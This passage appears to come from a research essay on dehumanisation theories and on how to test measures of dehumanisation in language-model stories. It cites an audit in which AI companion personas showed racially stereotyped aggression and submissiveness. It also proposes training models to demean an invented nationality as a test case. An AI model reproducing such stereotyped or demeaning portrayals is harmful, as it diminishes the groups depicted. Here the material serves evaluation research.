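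Bloom made a related point in an essay that New Savanna (2017) excerpts. He drew on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued that dealing with someone as a person involves attitudes such as gratitude, admiration, resentment and blame. By this standard, the grateful student in a tutoring story is clearly a person, but this is less clear for a character whom others only manage and never thank, blame or argue with.

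David Livingstone Smith, a philosopher who defends the concept of dehumanisation, accepts that perpetrators recognise their victims as human, but argues in *Real Dehumanization* (2025) that they also see the victims as subhuman. They can see that they are looking at a person, but supposed experts have told them that the person isn't really human. This contradiction makes the victims seem monstrous, much as a werewolf is more disturbing than a wolf. Smith uses this account to explain why propaganda can describe the same people as both vermin and criminals.

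Smith's theory is much narrower than Haslam's, and few polite stories would fit it. He recognises an "enfeebling" form of dehumanisation, which can affect some disabled people and doesn't involve seeing them as physically dangerous. But they must still seem to violate the boundary between human and subhuman, and needing help isn't enough for that. He also distinguishes dehumanisation from racism, sexism and ableism, so by his definition a story can be racist without dehumanising anyone.

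Among psychologists, Vaes and colleagues call Over's target a straw man because modern theories describe dehumanisation as a matter of degree. In their view, people who dehumanise others see them as lesser humans, not literally as another species. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, similarly argue that the challenges mostly apply to an exaggerated version of the theory, but they welcome some of the questions Over raises.

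The disagreement about measurement matters more for stories. Over suspects that supposedly human traits are mostly positive ones. If researchers had asked participants how humans differ from angels rather than from animals, the answers might have included greed and spite. Vaes and colleagues reply that "spiteful" is mainly a moral judgement, and that researchers have balanced positive and negative traits and emotions so that measures of humanness don't simply record approval.

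*Falsifying the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (Over, 2021) argues that this balance is misleading. Guilt is unpleasant to feel, but people who feel guilty seem nicer than people who don't. In one experiment, people said they were more likely to reply to an email that began by expressing disappointment, a complex emotion, than to one that began with anger, a basic one. The researchers concluded that complex emotions made the sender seem more human, but the disappointed sender may just have seemed more pleasant.

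Later evidence supports Over on one point. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024) reports six preregistered studies. They first reproduced an earlier finding that people who attributed fewer human traits to criminals wanted harsher punishments. Once the analysis accounted for how desirable the traits were, attributing undesirable traits to criminals predicted punishment, but denying them human traits did not. The studies covered only one kind of measure and one kind of harm, so they don't refute every theory of dehumanisation.

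Dehumanisation can also follow violence. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* (2025) describes the argument that perpetrators come to see their victims as less human to justify what they have done. A correlation between dehumanisation and violence therefore doesn't show which came first.

On the harms-based approach described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dehumanising someone means treating them in a way that harms or diminishes their humanity, whatever one believes about them. A story could then contribute to dehumanisation if it led people to treat a real group that way, even if it portrayed every character as fully human. To show this, researchers would need evidence about how readers behave.

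### Testing a measure of dehumanisation

Over proposes testing whether people deny other groups antisocial human traits as well as pleasant ones. Researchers could adapt this test to complex emotions in stories. The first two rows of the table follow Over's reasoning, and the third adds what paternalism would probably predict for a lower-status group.

| Explanation | Compassion and guilt | Scorn and spite |
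|---|---|---|
| Subtle dehumanisation | Fewer | Fewer |
| Preference for another group | Fewer | More |
| Paternalism | As many or more | Fewer |

Counts of scorn and spite would probably be too low in polite stories to show differences between groups. Researchers could ask models for stories about rivalry or betrayal, although the results might not apply to bedtime stories.

A second test compares a story measure with readers' judgements of dehumanisation. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test on their score of how human a text makes technology seem. Two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores and reached close agreement after two rounds (Cohen's kappa 0.87). Sentences with above-average scores were significantly more likely to have been labelled as describing technology as human. This shows that the score can detect when text makes technology seem human, but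 not that it can distinguish a fully human Maria from a slightly dehumanised one.

Readers' judgements aren't a perfect standard either. In *Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants* (2021), participants explained their ratings on the ape-to-human scale. Many who gave low ratings cited lawbreaking, and some had misunderstood the scale or reconsidered their answer. Existing measures of dehumanisation also correlate moderately at best, according to *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation* (2026). In one study, Americans rated obese people low on a direct scale but attributed as many complex emotions to them as to others. Researchers therefore need to say which theory a story measure is supposed to capture and compare the measure with ratings based on that theory.

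Agreement with readers could also come from something other than dehumanisation, such as stereotyping. A partial correlation estimates how strongly a measure $m$ and readers' dehumanisation ratings $d$ are related once stereotyping ratings $s$ are taken into account:

$$r_{md \cdot s} = \frac{r_{md} - r_{ms}\,r_{ds}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ms}^2)(1 - r_{ds}^2)}}$$

Suppose the measure correlates at 0.50 with the dehumanisation ratings and at 0.70 with the stereotyping ratings, and the two kinds of rating correlate at 0.60 with each other. The partial correlation between the measure and the dehumanisation ratings, controlling for stereotyping, is 0.14, so most of the measure's apparent ability to detect dehumanisation was due to stereotyping.

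An audit of AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners, shows how hard it can be to separate the two. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave three models personas with a stated race and had them answer two psychological questionnaires. The study used aggression to represent Haslam's animal-like form of dehumanisation and submissiveness to represent his machine-like form. Asian male personas were more submissive than White ones in all three models. Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male personas were more aggressive than White ones in the two models that anyone can download.

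These results match stereotypes, but the questionnaires are doubtful measures of dehumanisation. One submissiveness item is "I do what is expected of me even when I don't want to." A machine has no wishes to suppress, so agreeing implies a mind. One aggression item describes wondering what people want when they are especially nice, which requires the kind of thinking about motives that people seen as animal-like supposedly lack. A persona could score high on both questionnaires and still seem fully human.

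A third test would use a model deliberately trained to demean a group. If a measure didn't rise for such a model, a low score for an ordinary assistant would mean little. Hu and colleagues came close when they trained small models on partisan tweets, which greatly increased hostility towards "them". But they measured positive and negative sentences, so their experiment tested a measure of hostility rather than dehumanisation. The safest target would be an invented nationality, so that the model doesn't produce abuse of a real group.

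Blatant dehumanisation would be the easiest to detect. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) describes a scheme for identifying text that portrays a group as animals, vermin, disease, objects or demons. Calling a group rats would count, but saying that rats spread disease would not. Testing a measure on a model trained to make such comparisons would show whether the measure works at all, but not whether it could detect subtle dehumanisation in polite stories.

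A harder test would compare two polite models. Researchers could train one to give characters from the invented country fear and hunger but never guilt, nostalgia or private plans. The other would portray them as kind, thoughtful people who always need a neighbour's help. Both models would put the characters in the lower role equally often, but only the first would withhold the qualities that theories of dehumanisation describe. A valid measure of dehumanisation should give the first model a clearly higher score.
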